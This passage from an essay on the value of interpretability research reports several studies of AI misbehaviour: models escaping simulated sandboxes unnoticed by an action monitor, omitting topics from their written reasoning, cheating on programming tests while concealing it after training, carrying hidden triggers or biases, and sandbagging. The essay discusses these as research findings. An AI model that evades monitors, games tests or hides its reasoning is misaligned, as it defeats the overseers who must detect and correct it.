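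The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. When there was a cause to find, only 0.6% of the natural language autoencoder's outputs explicitly stated one. A planted secret is easier to notice because it can show up in the activations when nothing in the prompt mentions it. The cause of a natural fault is often visible in the prompt, and the difficulty is telling which part matters.

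Defenders say these tools are better at suggesting explanations than at confirming them. Karvonen and colleagues therefore looked at four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of some odd behaviour. In each case, Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

This is good evidence against relying on current activation-reading tools to explain ordinary faults, especially since an investigation that only edits prompts costs a dollar or two. It is weaker evidence about interpretability in general. The researchers didn't allow steering, because changing the model's internals would come close to running the experiment that Opus was supposed to predict. Developers also most need these tools when no prompt experiment can settle the question, as when a model may have recognised a test without mentioning it. Barez and colleagues treat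 it as an unsolved problem how to give AI investigators a clear advantage with mechanistic tools, which could be a reason for researchers either to avoid this work or to take it up.

### How many people work on it

Neel Nanda said in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that mechanistic interpretability had grown to "a couple of hundred people". By one count from that year, about 620 people worked full-time at technical AI safety organisations, about 120 of them at organisations devoted mainly to interpretability. The 120 excludes interpretability teams at organisations with a broader focus, such as Google DeepMind, and many university researchers.

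The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* gives estimates for narrower areas:

| Area | What researchers try to do | Full-time researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Explain how a network's parts produce its behaviour | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding | Break activations into features | 50–100 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | Apply simple tools to defined safety problems | 30–60 |
| Safeguards | Block harmful requests and outputs during use | More than 100 |
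| Monitoring written reasoning | Detect bad intentions in what a model writes | 10–100 |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Prove that outputs meet a specification | 10–100 |
| AI control | Limit the harm from a model that may be hostile | 5–50 |

These are rough guesses. The reviewers say they aren't specialists in most of the areas and spent only about two hours on each entry. The areas also overlap, so adding up the rows would count some people twice.

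Still, the number of researchers already in a field matters if each new one adds less than the one before. Suppose a field's benefit is *v* × ln(*n*), where *n* is the number of researchers and *v* is how promising the field is. The next researcher then adds about *v*/*n*. If reverse engineering has 150 people and AI control has 25, reverse engineering must be six times as promising for the next person to do as much good there as in AI control. Real fields don't follow a neat formula, and a very small one may need more people before it produces much at all.

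Nanda thinks too large a share of safety researchers work on interpretability, even though he leads an interpretability team and wants every area of safety to grow. Interpretability has attractive puzzles and better teaching materials for newcomers than newer areas such as AI control. Ngo, who is much more hopeful about basic research, agreed in 2023 that people were probably giving interpretability too much weight in junior researchers' projects.

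However, Nanda also warns against treating researchers as interchangeable. He thinks he would be much less effective in another field, because he enjoys interpretability problems and is motivated by quick results. Under the formula above, someone six times as productive in reverse engineering as in AI control should stay in reverse engineering. Funders can support a useful interpretability project with a small grant, because the work needs less computing power than much research on leading models. But a funder with a large budget may soon run out of good people to hire.

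### Breakthroughs and small improvements

Ngo objected mainly to Charbel-Raphaël's demand that researchers say in advance how their work will reduce risk. Nobody could have described the uses of electricity before anyone knew what it was, and Galileo would have struggled to give a practical reason for studying astronomy. Ngo thinks interpretability is the most promising way to reach a more principled understanding of deep learning, and that this alone is enough to recommend it.

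He returned to the subject in 2025, when DeepMind's team announced that it would choose projects for their likely effect on safety. He wrote that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially if they had considered only plans that would work within ten years. He also thought that much of AI safety research no longer even aimed at the kind of progress that could solve the problem. Still, he considered DeepMind's new approach more principled than most of the work he was criticising.

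Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from small improvements, and that many people sincerely believe such improvements can substantially reduce the risk from AI. Nanda agreed. He doesn't expect anything to "solve" alignment, and told Wiblin he had become more pessimistic about high-risk, high-reward work and more optimistic about safer bets.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as success. If every improvement in detecting deception makes a catastrophe somewhat less likely, modest projects are valuable even when none is decisive. But a hundred such projects could barely reduce the risk if only a full theory of how AI systems think would be enough.

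The value of a breakthrough also depends on when it arrives. Suppose it would take 15 years, and there is a 40% chance that dangerous AI takes longer than that to arrive. The breakthrough would then need to bring 2.5 times as much benefit as work that is useful now to have the same expected value. A real theory of deep learning could meet that standard, since it could be worth far more than 2.5 times as much as a better probe. But the researcher also has to multiply its benefit by the chance that the breakthrough happens at all. Ngo's examples can't be used to estimate that chance, because people remember Galileo and forget the curious people whose questions led nowhere.

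His argument also supports curiosity-driven research in general more than interpretability. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had helped to create the danger, since it drove much of the early progress in AI. Ngo answered that AI researchers had originally tried to understand thinking, but with deep learning they put this on hold to pursue scores that were easier to measure. If he is right, there is a gap to fill, but mathematical theories of learning or studies of training could fill it, as could taking finished networks apart.

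### When models stop writing down their reasoning

Until recently, people who doubted interpretability could instead read what models wrote while working on a problem. Nanda explained to Wiblin that a model with about 100 layers can perform at most about 100 steps in a row before it produces a token, and Nanda guesses that only 5 or 10 of them do useful work. To reason for longer, the model has to write something down and read it back, so a complicated plan had to be at least partly written out in text that people could read.

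Models can now do much more reasoning without writing it down. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives some of the figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models.

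Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models hide their reasoning unprompted.

The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the ability to reason without writing to how well a base model predicts text, which developers try to improve in pre-training. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what its reasoning shows. The researchers call both abilities imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect written reasoning to become harder to use for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

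Watching what a model does is another option, but it also has limits. The institute told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The test used a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

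These results make a reliable way of reading activations more valuable. Nanda compares the situation to being locked in a room and planning an escape, where a good brain scan would be much harder to fool than someone reading your notebook over your shoulder. But when Karvonen and colleagues tried their three tools on a model that reasons at length, they again found no benefit. The AI Security Institute says that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

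Researchers can also try to keep models' written reasoning informative for longer, but that work competes with interpretability for the same people. Charbel-Raphaël wants developers to avoid architectures that reason without producing text. Nanda warns against training a model to make its reasoning look good. He describes an OpenAI experiment in which models that cheated on programming tests said so in their reasoning. After the researchers trained the models not to say so, they still often cheated but no longer mentioned it.

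### False assurance

An unreliable explanation can be worse than none if people act on it. Nanda told Wiblin about an experiment in which researchers changed a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Asked for directions to the tower, the model gave a route to Rome, so the researchers seemed to have found and edited a fact. But they may have just added a much stronger association with Rome. When asked where Barack Obama was born after a mention of the Eiffel Tower, the edited model could answer "Rome". Unlearning methods that hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it can mislead a developer in the same way.

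Charbel-Raphaël has a similar worry about lists of features. If a model behaves badly only when it sees a secret trigger, he expects researchers who train a sparse autoencoder on text without the trigger to find no sign of deception. He also quotes Stephen Casper's complaint that work on sparse autoencoders led to a viral claim that interpretability would be solved. At least one policy memo stated that it had already been solved and that people worried about AI safety were being silly. This false assurance came from publicity and reached people who would never use sparse autoencoders.

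An imperfect interpretability tool can do harm if it leads developers to drop better tests. Suppose 10 of 100 models are deceptive, and a developer's behavioural tests catch 8 of them, so 2 get through. A new interpretability tool catches half of all deceptive models, independently of the tests. If the developer uses both, only 1 gets through. If the developer drops the tests because it trusts the tool, 5 get through. With a 25% chance that the developer drops the tests, the expected number is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2, the same as without the tool. If the chance is higher, the tool does more harm than good on average.

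Behavioural tests can also give false assurance, as the 0% result for Sonnet 4.5 did, but most people know that a model can behave well in a test and badly elsewhere. An account of what a model is "thinking" sounds like direct evidence, so readers may not ask how often such accounts are wrong. Researchers can reduce this danger by publishing a tool's failures on known cases along with its successes, as Sheshadri, Karvonen and their colleagues did.

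### One defence among several

DeepMind's plan for AGI safety, which Shah and colleagues published in April 2025, doesn't depend on any single method. It proposes two lines of defence against a model with the wrong goals. The first is to train the model well, partly by using AI to help people judge answers they couldn't check alone. The second is to monitor the model and limit access, so that the damage is contained if training fails. Interpretability is one of several techniques that support both. For example, it might show a supervisor why a model gave an answer, or give a monitor something to check besides the model's actions.

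Nanda defends the same arrangement with the "Swiss cheese" model of accident prevention, in which every layer of protection has holes but a danger has to pass through all of them to cause harm. He thinks that no field of safety research should promise certainty, and that detecting deceptive models with medium reliability would be extremely helpful. He makes a good case that interpretability is useful, but gives up the claim that it could make AI safe on its own. Amodei's target of reliably detecting most problems by 2027 is more ambitious.

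A new safety method adds protection only if it catches failures that the existing methods miss. On one group of models in AuditBench, the agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the models, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. But two of the tools that didn't use the models' internals reached 15. In contrast, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that testers couldn't reliably identify models that were hiding their abilities, and that methods using the internals showed more promise than those using outputs but raised false alarms. Another interpretability researcher would probably add more by working on this kind of concealment than by explaining faults that someone can diagnose by editing a prompt.
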